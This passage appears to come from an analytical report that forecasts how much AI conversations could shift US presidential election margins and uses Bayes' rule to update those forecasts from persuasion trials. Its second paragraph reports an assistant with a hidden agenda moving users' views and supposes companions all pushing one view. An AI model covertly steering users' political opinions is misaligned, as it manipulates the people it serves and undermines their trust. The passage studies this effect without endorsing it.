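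AI conversations are very unlikely to move the national margin in the 2028 American presidential election by a full percentage point. Suppose campaigns get 5% of voters into a persuasive chat, several times as many as they would get by texting everyone at today's engagement rates. A tenth of those voters would still have to switch sides to move the margin by one point. That seems unlikely, given that an AI moved preferences between presidential candidates by only about two points in the 2024 American experiment. The chance of a one-point change is perhaps 3%, mostly because widely used assistants might favour one side.

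Assistants could matter more than texts. The one with a hidden agenda in the experiment by Velez and colleagues moved its users by about 1.1 points. If 15% of adults had daily AI companions, as the panel surveyed by Murphy and colleagues expects by 2030, and all of those companions pushed the same view equally well, average opinion among all adults would move by

0.15 × 1.1 ≈ 0.17 points.

That is more than twice the shift a campaign could expect from texting every adult once. It would require every major provider to push the same view, so it is closer to an upper limit than a prediction.

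### Updating the forecast

Bayes' rule shows how far a new result should change a probability. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that combining personal data and emotional skill adds at least 3 percentage points, which is higher than the 20% given above. Researchers then compare the full system with its plain version, using about 930 people in each group, and find no statistically significant difference.

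If the true gain is 3 pp, a trial of that size has about a 10% chance of finding nothing significant. If the true gain is only 1 pp, the chance is about 80%. The forecaster's new probability is

(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.03 / 0.59 ≈ 5%.

Someone who started at 20% would end at about 3%, and should then give the two-part forecast no more than a 3% chance. The result would lower the forecast of the total effect much less, because most of the expected growth comes from better general models. The central estimate would fall by roughly 0.6 pp, and the chance of reaching 18 pp would drop from 40% to about a third.

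A significant gain in the same trial would raise the hopeful forecaster's 30% to about 66%:

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.27 / 0.41 ≈ 66%.

The size of both updates depends on what gain the forecaster expects if it is below 3 pp. The 80% figure assumes a true gain of 1 pp. With a true gain of 2.5 pp, the trial would find no significant effect only 23% of the time, and a null result would lower the forecast from 30% to about 16%, instead of to 5%. The forecaster should therefore write down the likelihoods before seeing the result, when it is less tempting to choose ones that protect the original forecast.

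If the trial also includes a neutral chat, it would give a new estimate of the best model's total effect. That estimate and the gain over the plain version would both depend on the same group of people using the full system. If that group were unusually easy to persuade, both would look too large, so the forecaster shouldn't count them as two independent pieces of evidence.
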